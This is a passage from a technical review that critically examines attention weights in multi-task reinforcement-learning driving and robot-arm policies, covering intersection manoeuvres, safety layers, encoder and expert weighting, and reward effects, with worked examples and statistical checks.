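action = Decoder(Σᵢ weightᵢ vᵢ, task encoding)

If the attention layer does not receive the task vector, identical vehicle states give identical weights for every manoeuvre. Suppose car A is oncoming and has a weight of 0.665. If only the task vector changes, from a left turn to a right turn, the weight stays at 0.665. The decoder may respond to the change by waiting in one case and driving on in the other, but the two attention maps would be identical and so could not explain the difference.

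If the task encoding also entered the query, the attention weights could change with the task even when the traffic stayed the same. Take the earlier scaled scores of 0 for the ego vehicle, 2 for car A and 1 for car B, and suppose that switching to the right-turn task lowers car A's score to 0. Car A's weight then falls from 0.665 to 0.212, and car B's rises from 0.245 to 0.576. An attention map from such a network could show this difference between tasks.

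In the network of Liu and colleagues, weights in recorded drives could differ between manoeuvres even if the task vector did not affect attention. The query depends on the ego vehicle's state, which includes a lane code. If cars that turn left usually start from the left lane, this code partly indicates the task. The ego vehicle also rotates as it turns, which changes the relative positions and headings of the other cars, and its speed may differ between manoeuvres. An average weight of 0.5 on oncoming cars before left turns and 0.3 before right turns would therefore not show that the task vector influences attention. Anyone with the trained network could test for that influence by changing only the task vector at one recorded moment and recomputing the weights.

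Keeping the task out of the attention layer also limits what the decoder can use. It receives one weighted blend of the vehicles, which has to serve all three manoeuvres. If the weights almost exclude a car that matters only for left turns, the decoder can't recover that car's information when the task is a left turn. Training may therefore produce weights that compromise between the manoeuvres, and a car could get a high weight during a right turn mainly because such cars matter during left turns.

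### Other ways to supply the task

More recent designs put task information in several places. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the need to represent both interactions between vehicles and the context of the particular task in situations where several tasks meet, such as roundabouts. Wu, Duan and colleagues, in *Risk-Aware Multi-Task Hybrid-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise object that methods for connected vehicles often neglect the characteristics of each task.

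The policy of Peng and colleagues also handles left turns, right turns and going straight, but its state lists only the position, speed and heading of each vehicle. The goal goes to a separate controller, which plans the car's movement by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. The policy gives the controller a waypoint, a reference speed and a lane-change decision. At the start of a manoeuvre, the policy receives the same inputs for different goals if the traffic scene is the same. If such a policy had an attention layer, the attention weights could not differ between the tasks until the car's own movement differed.

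A separate branch for the extra input is also common outside intersection driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a policy with one encoder each for the ego vehicle, nearby road users and the road. A variant adds a fourth encoder for a vector that sets the driving style through the reward coefficients. The network combines the encoders' outputs only afterwards, so the features from the road-user encoder do not depend on the driving style.

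Benabdelouahad and colleagues supply the route as ten waypoint tokens in the same list as the vehicles and road points. The manoeuvre is then something that can itself receive attention weight. Changing the route can change the weight on a car, because all tokens share a total of 1. But this alone need not change the balance between two cars. In a single layer, the ratio of their weights is

a_A / a_B = exp(s_A − s_B)

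The waypoints do not appear in this ratio, so they can change it only if the query or the cars' keys already contain information about the route, for example from an earlier layer.

Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving*, add the ego vehicle's state only after the attention layer. The layer uses four learned queries, which are the same in every scene after training, and takes its keys and values from the other vehicles. With four queries and four heads, each of these vehicles has 16 weights at every moment. The weights still depend indirectly on the ego vehicle's movement, because the other vehicles' positions and velocities are given relative to the ego vehicle. The researchers accept that this design makes attention maps harder to extract. In one of their figures, the thickness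 of lines from the ego vehicle to other vehicles represents interaction, although the ego vehicle doesn't supply a query in this network.

Contreras and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three scenarios, so their network has no task vector. Unlike the 2019 intersection study, theirs compares ego-attention with Deep Sets, which adds up all vehicles with equal weight. On unprotected left turns, 27.4 per cent of test runs ended early with ego-attention and 32.6 per cent with Deep Sets, a difference within the usual margin of error for 500 runs each. On the highway, the figures were 0 and 8.8 per cent, a much clearer advantage for ego-attention. Their own network drove fastest at the intersection, but 43.2 per cent of its runs there ended early.

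Attention can also be used outside the network that chooses the action. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) uses it in a risk predictor, whose estimates of long-term collision risk become part of the reward. The predictor's attention weights would show which vehicles are weighted most in the risk estimate, but the trained policy might depend on different vehicles.

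### What attention adds to the driving

Liu and colleagues trained TD3 with and without attention and the safety layer. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average time. They repeated the experiment in CARLA, a simulator with more realistic vehicle dynamics. By the end of training there, the other cars no longer tried to avoid the ego vehicle.

| Training | TD3 alone | With attention | With safety layer | With both |
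|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, SUMO | 92.4%, 12.37 s | 94.5%, 13.08 s | 93.9%, 14.56 s | 98.3%, 10.35 s |
| Three tasks, SUMO | 90.9%, 16.48 s | 91.2%, 7.52 s | 93.2%, 17.04 s | 97.1%, 9.40 s |
| One task, CARLA | 88.6%, 13.0 s | 81.8%, 11.6 s | 89.1%, 11.7 s | 89.6%, 10.5 s |
| Three tasks, CARLA | 88.1%, 11.2 s | 88.0%, 8.3 s | 88.5%, 8.8 s | 91.2%, 9.64 s |

In SUMO, all of these figures are for left turns, including those for the policy trained on three tasks. Attention alone cut that policy's average time by more than half but raised its success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. A success rate p measured over n episodes has a standard error of

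√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 91 per cent and 1,000 episodes, this is 0.9 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95 per cent margin of about 2.5 points either way. An increase of 0.3 points could therefore easily be chance. (The main comparison used 1,000 episodes, and its figures for the complete method reappear in this experiment, so the number was probably the same.)

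The 2.3-point gain from the safety layer alone is also just within its margin of error. The effect of adding attention to a policy that already had the safety layer is clearer. The success rate rose from 93.2 to 97.1 per cent, much more than chance would explain in a sample of 1,000 episodes, and the average time fell from 17.04 to 9.40 seconds.

It is hard to tell whether attention made the policy safer, because the results don't separate collisions from timeouts when counting failures. A slow policy that often runs out of time could have the same success rate as a fast one that often crashes. Liu and colleagues also observe that attention made exploration more aggressive in CARLA.

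The largest drop in success occurs in CARLA, where attention alone lowered the left-turn policy's success from 88.6 to 81.8 per cent. The number of test episodes there is not stated, but a 6.8-point drop would exceed the 95 per cent margin even with 300 episodes per policy. Attention alone left the three-task policy's success almost unchanged, at 88.0 per cent.

Training is also a source of error, because two runs of the same design can produce policies of different quality. Testing one trained policy 1,000 times doesn't measure that variation. Liu and colleagues averaged their CARLA training curves over five runs but do not state how much the final success rates varied between runs. They report that attention made training oscillate considerably, which means the final result depends partly on when training stops. The drop to 81.8 per cent may therefore reflect an unlucky stopping point as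 well as a weakness of the design.

In the SUMO results, attention alone did slightly better than the safety layer in both success and time with one task, but with three tasks it improved mainly the time. Liu and colleagues guess that training on several tasks makes it harder for the attention module to converge. Research on other multi-task systems makes this reasonable. *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how tasks that share a network interfere with each other, because a change that helps one task can harm another. In the intersection policy, all three manoeuvres share the same query and key settings, and if the task vector bypasses them, the layer can't adopt different weights for different tasks.

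Yu and colleagues address interference by making the shared network depend more on the task. A small network uses the task's identity to set up a mask generator, which produces a number between 0 and 1 for each shared feature. The system then multiplies each feature by its number. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with fixed goals, the system reached a success rate of 95 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a network that received the task code along with the state and 65 per cent for one with separate output layers for each task. The system also spends more training time on tasks it performs badly, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to the mask alone. Robot-arm tasks also differ from driving through intersections, where the manoeuvres have much in common.

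The CARLA results do not fit the guess well. Attention alone hurt the single-task policy and had little effect on the three-task policy. But the two rows may not be directly comparable, because a random policy succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the single-task tests and 63.1 per cent of the multi-task tests. This suggests that the multi-task tests included easier manoeuvres, which could have hidden some of the damage on left turns. Reporting each manoeuvre separately, with several trained policies for each design, would show whether multi-task training explains the difference.

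### Two frames as evidence of interpretability

Liu and colleagues support their claim of better interpretability with only two pictures, and they don't name the manoeuvre in the captions or the text. The pictures therefore can't show how the weights behave across tasks, which is what distinguishes this policy from Leurent and Mercat's. Three maps of the same traffic, one for each task vector, would have been more informative. If the task does bypass the attention layer, all three would have been identical.

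One of the pictures shows weight on the ego vehicle in a quiet scene, which can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Leurent and Mercat's network, the ego vehicle's state reaches the decoder directly as well as through attention. Liu and colleagues do not describe a direct path. Without one, the ego vehicle's speed and lane could reach the decoder only through the weighted sum, so the policy would need to put some weight on the ego vehicle to use them.

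Empty slots could distort the maps as well. When there are fewer than five other vehicles, the unused slots in the state are filled with zeros. The network can learn to recognise these slots, because the sine and cosine of a real heading are never both 0. But each one still takes a share of the weight unless the layer excludes it from the softmax, and no such exclusion appears in the description of the layer. If there is one other car with a scaled score of 2, and the ego vehicle and the four empty slots each have a score of 0, the car's weight is 0.596 and the ego vehicle's is 0.081. The empty slots together hold the remaining 0.323, which a map that colours only vehicles would leave out.

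### The safety layer changes the action after attention

The actor's output is not always the speed that the car receives. A safety layer can change it first. This layer is a separate neural network that Liu and colleagues trained in advance on 4 million steps of random driving in SUMO. It predicts how the action will affect a measure of danger based on time to collision. If c is the current value of this measure, C is its limit and f(s) is the predicted effect of each part of the action, the layer requires that

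c + f(s)ᵀa ≤ C

When the actor's proposal π(s) would break this rule, the layer makes the smallest change that satisfies it:

a* = π(s) − λ f(s), where λ = (f(s)ᵀπ(s) + c − C) / (f(s)ᵀf(s))

If the proposal satisfies the rule, λ is 0 and the action stays the same. In an example where the proposal would break the rule, the actor proposes a⁺ = 0.8 and a⁻ = 0.1, their predicted effects are 0.5 and −0.5, and the current value of c − C is −0.2. The predicted excess is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.15, so λ = 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The corrected outputs are 0.65 and 0.25. If both outputs range from 0 to 1, the target speed falls from 7.65 to 6.3 metres per second.

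The attention map belongs to the actor, so it can help to explain only the actor's proposal of 7.65. The safety layer, a network without attention, reduces this to 6.3 and may respond to a different car. In the three-task policy, the safety layer's inputs are the ego vehicle's speed and lane, the nearest other vehicle and the code for the manoeuvre. The actor might place most of its attention weight on an oncoming car 30 metres away while the safety layer slows the ego vehicle because of a car 5 metres away. A viewer who saw the map and the braking together could easily attribute the braking to the wrong car. Because the safety layer receives the manoeuvre code, the task also directly influences the correction, even if it has no direct influence on the attention weights.

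Liu and colleagues do not report how often the layer changed an action. With their SUMO settings, the rule applies when the predicted time to collision falls below 0.1/0.85, or about 0.12 seconds, so corrections should be rare unless the predictions are inaccurate. Their results also suggest that the layer's direct effect is small. When they added it to a trained three-task attention policy only at test time, success in SUMO rose from 91.2 to 91.7 per cent. The policy trained with the layer reached 97.1 per cent.

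Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the actor learns while the layer is present. During training, the program stores the corrected action and its result, so the critic learns mainly from corrected driving. The actor may become more careful, or it may learn to leave some close encounters to the safety layer. In that case, a nearby car could have a low attention weight in the actor and still determine the ego vehicle's speed. Switching the layer off after training would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the published experiments only add it to a policy trained without it. Recording both the proposed and the executed speed for each frame of an attention map would at least show whether the map concerns the action the car carried out.

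## What else can attention choose between in a multi-task policy?

In the intersection policy of Liu and colleagues, attention assigns weights that sum to 1 across the vehicles. Other work on multi-task attention often applies the weights to something else. Some networks weight parts of the network itself, while others weight regions of a camera image, with a separate set of weights for each route command. In a third group, "multi-task" means that one network produces several outputs, such as a steering angle and the colour of a traffic light. A weight of 0.7 means something different in each case, so readers of an attention map need to know what the weights apply to.

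### Sub-networks

One way to reduce interference between tasks is to divide the network into parts and let each task rely on the parts that suit it. Bräm, Brunner and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for grid worlds and the game Connect Four, without assuming which tasks would help each other. A softmax gives each sub-network a weight based on the current state and the task's identity, and the policy combines the sub-networks in those proportions. They trained the policy with A3C, in which several copies of an actor-critic agent gather experience in parallel.

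Bräm and colleagues plot the weights for each task, and one sub-network goes almost unused. Plots like this are well suited to showing how a network divides its capacity, but they reveal much less about the scene. Suppose a driving policy puts a weight of 0.7 on one sub-network before left turns, and every sub-network receives the full list of vehicles. The weight shows how much that sub-network contributes to the blend, but not whether the oncoming car mattered.

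Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, apply attention to encoders, the early parts of a network that turn the observation into a vector. Their system, CARE, also receives a short description of the task, such as "open a drawer". A language model, which stays fixed during training, converts the description into 768 numbers, and a small network reduces these to a context vector c. If eⱼ is the output of encoder j for the current state, then

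(w₁, w₂, …) = softmax(e₁ · c, e₂ · c, …)

z = Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight on encoder j and z is the combined description of the state.

The task description stays the same throughout a task, but the encoders' outputs change with the state, so the weights can change at every step. Each encoder's output serves as both key and value. Suppose three encoders have dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with the context vector, which gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first encoder's output doubles in length, its dot product rises to 4 and its weight to 0.936. Its contribution to z becomes about 2.8 times as large, because its weight has risen and its value has doubled.

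Sodhani and colleagues tested CARE on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pushing a puck. They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that also encourages varied actions. On ten tasks, CARE had a success rate of 84 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary multi-task SAC and 90 per cent for separate agents trained on one task each. On 50 tasks, the rates were 54, 36 and 74 per cent, respectively.

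Much of this gain does not depend on choosing between encoders. A version with the task description but only one encoder reached 79 per cent on ten tasks and 48 per cent on 50. The further improvement from using several encoders was not statistically significant in either case. CARE also passes the context vector directly to the policy along with z, so the policy could distinguish the tasks even if the attention weights were the same for all of them.

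Sodhani and colleagues call the learned representations interpretable. As support, they show that among the ten tasks, those with similar descriptions, such as the ones that involve a drawer, have more similar context vectors. But the language model's vectors already have a similar pattern before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that the context vectors preserve similarities in the text. Showing that an encoder specialises in drawers would require comparing the attention weights on that encoder across tasks, then switching it off to see whether mainly the drawer tasks fail.

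They also tried assigning encoders to skills and objects by hand, which worked well. Each encoder's meaning is clearer in that version because the designers chose which tasks would use it.

Learned components may not have such distinct roles. *Contrastive Modules with Temporal Attention for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that, without constraints, some modules may learn similar functions. If two encoders compute nearly the same thing, changing their weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 looks like a large change on the attention map but barely affects the result. The paper's method trains the modules to differ from one another and lets their weights vary over time within a task.

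### Whole policies as experts

Attention can also combine complete policies, often called experts. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (Arora, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning method of this kind, published by Cheng, Dong and colleagues in 2023. A shared network extracts features from the state, and each expert turns these into a key and a value. The method learns a vector for each task from experience, without a text description, and uses it to direct the attention.

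Arora's own design, LEXPOL, sets the weights from the task description alone. Several policies each propose an action aᵢ for the current state, and a small network called the gate turns the description into weights:

action = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

These weights are easier to connect to behaviour than weights on encoders, because they multiply the proposed actions. If one driving policy proposes 8 metres per second and another proposes 2, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a target speed of 6.2, and swapping them gives 3.8. If both policies propose 8, the weights make no difference. The weights also don't show why the first policy proposed 8, which may depend on any car in its input.

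Arora compared the designs on the same robot-arm benchmark, training each with ten random seeds for 2 million steps per task. The table gives mean success rates and standard errors.

| Design | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0.82 ± 0.054 | 0.56 ± 0.032 |
| Attention over experts, 2023 | 0.78 ± 0.034 | 0.53 ± 0.059 |
| LEXPOL | 0.86 ± 0.063 | 0.64 ± 0.057 |
| LEXPOL combined with CARE | 0.90 ± 0.075 | 0.68 ± 0.049 |
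| A separate agent for each task | 0.93 ± 0.051 | 0.72 ± 0.070 |

LEXPOL's lead over CARE on ten tasks is 0.04, about half the standard error of the difference. Arora reports that LEXPOL's advantage over CARE and the 2023 method is not statistically significant. After 100,000 steps, the combined system did worse than LEXPOL alone, which Arora attributes to the difficulty of training more networks, but after 2 million steps it did best.

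A second experiment used a T-shaped maze with a red goal at one end and a blue goal at the other. Arora trained a separate policy for each goal, froze both, and trained the gate on the instruction to visit red first and blue second. The published map colours each position by the dominant policy, with darker shades where it dominates more strongly.

This map is hard to reconcile with the gate as described. The instruction stays the same as the agent moves, so a gate that receives only the text should give the same weights at every position. The agent also has to leave the red goal by the path it took to get there. If the frozen policies respond only to position, a fixed blend of them would favour the same movement at each point on that path, whether the agent is approaching the goal or leaving it. Either the gate receives some other input, or the map shows something other than the gate's weights.

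Average success rates can also hide tasks that a policy has barely learned. In *Shared-unique Features and Task-aware Prioritized Sampling on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2024) found that leading methods with good averages did extremely poorly on a few tasks. In their test on ten tasks with randomly placed objects, CARE succeeded 78.2 per cent of the time. A component with a high weight on a failed task may not have learned anything useful for it, so it helps to check the success rate for each task before interpreting its weights.

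Language can also direct experts in imitation learning. *MoE-ACT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse mixture of experts, conditioned on language, to control a two-armed robot. Only a few experts in a sparse mixture process each input, so an expert left out at some step has no direct effect at that step. A small weight would not support such a firm conclusion.

### Image regions for each route command

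*Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) presents a driving policy that weights regions of a camera image. The policy learned by imitation from about 14 hours of recorded driving in CARLA. It receives one of four commands: follow the lane, go straight, turn left or turn right. Each command has its own attention layer and final layers, but all four share the network that first processes the image.

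That shared network supplies features for 48 overlapping boxes, 32 of them small. The policy joins these features into one long vector r and computes the weights from it:

weights = softmax(rW + b)

Each command has its own learned values of W and b. This layer has no queries or keys, and the weight on one box can depend on the contents of all the others. A high weight on the right-hand kerb may therefore result from something on the left.

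When Cultrera and colleagues scored each box from its own contents alone, success on routes with one turn fell from 97 to 47 per cent. They explain that the layer had no information about where each box was in the image.

The published maps show the same scenes under all four commands, a comparison missing for the intersection policy of Liu and colleagues. The weight is usually on the lower right of the image for a right turn and on the upper left for a left turn. Cultrera and colleagues suggest this is because a car turning right can follow the kerb, while a car turning left has to cross the road and join the one beyond. When the command is to go straight, the weight covers both sides of the road.

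These maps show that the command can change the weights, which follows from having separate layers. They can't show whether the policy uses the kerb to steer. The policy outputs only a steering angle, with the throttle held constant, so a weight on the car ahead can't explain braking.

Overlapping boxes can also distort such a map. The small boxes are 150 pixels wide, a quarter of the image's width, and start 30 pixels apart. Within one row of boxes, five cover a pixel near the centre, but only one covers a pixel at the left edge. If a map adds up the weights of all boxes that cover a pixel, the centre will look brighter even when every box has the same weight.

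When Cultrera and colleagues retrained the network without the small boxes, its average success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, while its attention maps became much coarser. A policy can therefore drive almost as well without the detail that makes the maps look informative. Because the network was retrained, the result doesn't show how much the original one used the small boxes.

Over the whole benchmark, the policy with attention succeeded in 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 69 per cent for a version without it. The version without attention also processed the whole image instead of separate boxes, so the difference may not come from the attention weights alone.

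### Several outputs from one network

In *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues (2021) use "multi-task" to describe a network with several kinds of output. From one camera image, the network predicts what each pixel belongs to, how far away it is, and whether a traffic light is red, yellow or green. It also outputs steering, throttle and brake. They trained the network on all these outputs together, using imitation and supervised learning in CARLA.

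Each output has its own attention modules, which scale the image features by position and by channel (a channel is one kind of feature the network has learned to detect). These standard modules give each weight a value between 0 and 1, but the weights need not sum to 1, so one weight can rise without the others falling, unlike with softmax.

A map of these weights could show where the network strengthens features for a particular output. Weight on a red light in the traffic-light module would relate to classifying the light, and the car might still fail to brake. The control module would be more relevant to braking, but it receives only image features. The route command enters later, so the same image gives the same control weights whether the car is about to turn left or right.

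Ishihara and colleagues made their published maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which parts of the image features most affect a chosen output. The maps therefore do not show these weights. Grad-CAM also works on networks without attention, so the researchers could compare networks with and without it. With attention, the maps for control covered narrower areas, such as the centre of the road or the car ahead. The map for the traffic-light output covered the light but left out the red spot itself. This is surprising because the network has to identify the colour, and it means the bright area may not be the exact evidence the network used.

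Attention improved most of the driving results. In an unfamiliar town with other traffic, the success rate rose from 82 to 91 per cent, and on straight routes there the share of red lights crossed fell from 10.3 to 5.4 per cent. On a harder benchmark, in dense traffic in the training town, the share of red lights crossed rose from 3.0 to 10.7 per cent. The 10.7 per cent figure has a standard deviation of 19.1 points over three training runs, so it is not a reliable estimate for a typical run.

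*CADRE* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines several outputs with reinforcement learning, but in separate stages. It first trains a perception network on recorded driving. The network's visual branch reconstructs an image of the route, labels the camera image and classifies traffic lights, while its control branch predicts the recorded steering and throttle. A query from each branch sets attention weights on the other branch's features.

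These weights apply to entries of an abstract feature vector, and those entries have no fixed place in the image. A plot could show which features the supervised stage emphasised, but connecting them to a car or a traffic light would take further work. The network also adds the unweighted features to the weighted sum, so a feature with a low weight can still reach the policy.

Zhao and colleagues then freeze the perception network and train a separate driving policy on its output with PPO. The reward therefore never changes how the network computes the attention weights. The same camera image and route produce the same weights before and after reinforcement learning, even though the driving may have changed completely. The policy also combines features from eight consecutive frames, so the weights for one frame cover only part of its input.

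The table sets out the designs by what they weight and how their designers trained them.

| Design | What has weights | What sets the weights | What a map could show | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bräm and colleagues | Sub-networks | State and task identity | Which sub-networks a task uses | Reinforcement learning |
| Sodhani and colleagues | Encoders | State and task description | Which encoders contribute at each step | Reinforcement learning |
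| Cheng and colleagues | Expert networks | Shared features and a learned task vector | Which experts a task uses | Reinforcement learning |
| Arora | Proposed actions | Task description | Each policy's share in the action | Reinforcement learning |
| Cultrera and colleagues | Image regions | Image and route command | Where the weight lies under each command | Imitation learning |
| Ishihara and colleagues | Image positions and channels | Image, separately for each kind of output | Where features are strengthened for an output | Imitation and supervised learning |
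| Zhao and colleagues | Visual and control features | Camera image and route | Which features the perception stage emphasised | Supervised learning, then reinforcement learning |

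## Do the weights change with the reward and the task?

Because training shapes attention weights through their effect on the reward, a network trained on a different reward might weight the same scene differently. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. The agents' attention weights differed considerably, but it is hard to tell whether the rewards caused the differences, because only one network was trained per reward.

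### Three rewards for one architecture

The agents come from *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), an open framework for training driving policies on recorded traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds and is divided into steps of a tenth of a second. The ego vehicle follows the recorded drive for the first second, and then the agent controls its acceleration and steering. In the main test, the other road users replay their recorded paths and don't react to the ego vehicle, so the car behind may run into it if it drives more slowly than the recorded driver did.

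In the agents' encoder, 16 learned queries attend to the 280 tokens, and four more attention layers process the results. Charraut and colleagues found that, over three training runs, agents with this encoder completed 97.3 per cent of scenes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. Agents with a plain encoder for each kind of input completed 87.5 per cent.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues took their attention weights from the layer where the queries first attend to the tokens. They do not say whether that layer was in the actor or the critic, and V-Max's encoders can be used in both. The table lists the three rewards and the average success rate over three training runs with each.

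| Reward | Terms at each step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road and running a red light | 96.7% |
| Minimal | The basic terms, −0.2 for being off the planned route, +0.2 for progress along it | 97.3% |
| Complete | The minimal terms, +0.2 for comfortable driving, −0.1 for speeding, and a penalty for a short time to collision (TTC) | 97.4% |

The TTC penalty is

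−0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

with TTC in seconds. At 0.6 seconds it costs the agent 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 per step. At 1.5 seconds or more it is zero.

The success rates are nearly the same, but agents with similar success rates can drive very differently. Charraut and colleagues compared three rewards of a similar kind. With safety penalties alone, agents covered 79 per cent of the recorded driver's distance. Adding route terms raised this to 165 per cent. Adding a further reward for speed and comfort raised it to 200 per cent, but also produced the least comfortable driving of the three. Charraut and colleagues suggest that the incentive to drive fast outweighed the one for comfort. A reward term therefore doesn't guarantee the behaviour it is meant to encourage, and there is even less reason to assume that it produces a matching pattern of attention.

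### Why the correlation is computed within each drive

Benabdelouahad and colleagues first asked whether attention on other road users rises with the risk of collision. For the complete agent, the average correlation within a drive was +0.29. When they pooled all 3,676 recorded moments from the 50 scenarios, the correlation was only +0.09.

Pooling moments from different drives can hide a relationship that holds within each drive. Suppose a quiet drive has risk scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 at three moments, with 8, 9 and 10 per cent of attention on other road users. A drive along a busy street has scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with 3, 4 and 5 per cent. In each drive, attention on other road users rises with risk, so the rank correlation is +1. Across all six moments it is −0.54, because the riskier drive has less attention on other road users throughout.

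The researchers therefore computed a rank correlation ρ for each scenario and then averaged the results with the Fisher transformation:

z = arctanh(ρ)

They averaged the z values and converted the mean back into a correlation. This gives strong correlations more influence than a plain average would. For example, correlations of 0.8 and 0 combine to 0.5 instead of 0.4.

They left out 19 of the 50 scenarios because risk hardly varied in them. This rule is sound, since it depends on the risk and not on the attention, but the pooled figure still covers all 50. Part of the gap between +0.09 and +0.29 may therefore come from leaving out the 19. Pooling only the other 31 would have shown how much.

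The confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.44 appears to treat each scenario as a single observation, which is appropriate. If it had treated all moments as independent, it would have been much narrower, from about 0.25 to 0.33. The claims about individual scenarios are less secure. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report that 81 per cent of the 31 correlations were statistically significant on their own. But the traffic changes little in a tenth of a second, so successive moments largely repeat each other. If neighbouring values of both risk and attention had a correlation of 0.9, for instance, 80 moments would contain about as much information as

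80 × (1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81) ≈ 8

independent ones. With 80 independent moments, a correlation above about 0.22 is significant. With eight, it has to exceed about 0.7.

### What the risk score measures

The risk score depends on how the researchers estimate the time to collision with each road user j:

TTC = (d − g) / closing speed

closing speed = (v_ego − vⱼ) cos Δθ

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two vehicles, g is an allowance for their size, and Δθ is the difference between their headings. The score uses the shortest TTC among the road users in view.

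If v stands for speed, as the formula suggests, the formula works for a car ahead in the same lane but not for oncoming traffic. Two cars that approach head-on at 10 metres per second each have a closing speed of 20 metres per second, but the formula gives (10 − 10) × (−1) = 0, so the risk score is zero until they crash. The score can also be high when there is no danger. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second towards a parked car that faces the same way at the side of the road, and d − g is 10 metres, the TTC is one second. The risk score is then 0.67, even if the ego vehicle will pass well clear of the parked car.

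The code may handle these cases better than the printed formula. If it doesn't, the score is closer to a measure of whether a slower vehicle is nearby than of the risk of a crash. The correlation of +0.29 would then be further evidence that nearer vehicles get more attention, which is also the simpler explanation of the maps from single-task policies.

In the complete agent, the share of attention on other road users rose by 77 per cent, from 3.9 per cent when the risk score was below 0.2 to 6.8 per cent when it was above 0.7. But this figure covers only 16 scenarios, which the researchers chose because the correlation between risk and attention there exceeded 0.3, so a substantial increase was almost certain. An agent's attention can also rise with risk without any reward for keeping a safe TTC. The minimal agent has no TTC penalty, yet its share rose by 89 per cent, from 2.5 to 4.6 per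 cent. In the one scenario for which the paper gives results for all three agents, the correlation was 0.77 for the complete agent, 0.76 for the minimal agent and 0.99 for the basic agent.

Attention was spread slightly more evenly in dangerous phases than in calm ones. Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured its spread over the five groups of tokens as entropy, which runs from 0 bits, when one group has all the attention, to 2.32 bits, when all five have equal shares. The average was 1.77 bits in calm phases and 1.80 in dangerous ones. They attribute the increase to attention moving from the road, which has the largest share, to other road users, which have a small one. Entropy can't show whether attention concentrates on a particular car, because all other road users count as one group.

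### Attention to the route, the road and other road users

The three agents differ most in their attention to the ten waypoints that mark the planned route. These receive 7.1 per cent of attention in the basic agent, 33.5 per cent in the minimal agent and 16.4 per cent in the complete agent. Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that attention to the route depends on the navigation content of the reward. They argue that an agent with no reward for following the route has no reason to monitor it.

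The table compares each group's share of the attention with its share of the 280 tokens. If all tokens had the same weight, the 10 waypoint tokens would receive 10/280, or 3.6 per cent, of the attention. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other groups.

| Tokens | Share of tokens | Basic | Minimal | Complete | Complete ÷ share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route waypoints | 3.6% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% | 4.6 |
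| Road points | 71.4% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% | 0.73 |
| Other road users | 14.3% | – | 4.2% | 5.6% | 0.39 |
| Ego vehicle and traffic lights | 10.7% | – | 19.6% | 25.9% | 2.4 |

Even in the basic agent, a waypoint receives about twice the attention it would get under an even split, although the reward has no term for following the route. The waypoints also show where the road leads, so they may help an agent stay on it. The weights do not support the researchers' description of the route as nearly irrelevant to this agent.

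The navigation explanation doesn't account well for the difference between the minimal and complete agents either. Their route terms are identical, yet the complete agent gives the waypoints half as much attention. Attention may instead depend on how large the route terms are relative to the rest of the reward. Testing this would require agents with route terms of several sizes.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute the drop to the TTC penalty, which they say redirects attention towards other road users. But of the 17.1 percentage points that the waypoints lose, other road users gain only 1.4. The road gains 9.4, and the ego vehicle and traffic lights together gain 6.3. The complete reward also adds terms for speed and comfort along with the TTC penalty, and a speed limit could plausibly make the road or the ego vehicle's own state more useful. Training three more agents, each with only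 one of the new terms, would help separate their effects.

The researchers make the same correction for token counts, dividing each group's attention by its share of the tokens. They report the results for the waypoints, the ego vehicle and the road, and conclude that their findings do not depend on group size. They do not report the result for other road users, which is 5.6/14.3 = 0.39, so an average token for another road user has a little over half the weight of an average road token. Even at high risk in the 16 selected scenarios, the result for other road users is only 6.8/14.3 = 0.48.

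The paper's example maps give a different impression because they show a scenario that is far from typical. Other road users receive 14.4 per cent of the attention in its calm phases, compared with an average of 5.6 per cent. In its dangerous phases, each token for another road user receives five to eight times as much attention as a road token.

The correction counts every token, but some may be empty. The encoder has 40 tokens for other road users, enough for eight of them at five moments each. If only two are nearby, 30 of those tokens are empty. If the network ignores the empty ones, the 5.6 per cent of attention falls on the other ten, and each receives about one and a half times an even share. The figure of 0.39 is therefore an average over all 40 tokens and may understate the weight on a token that describes a road user. Dividing by the number of occupied tokens at each moment would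 be more accurate.

### Attention to other vehicles in calm traffic

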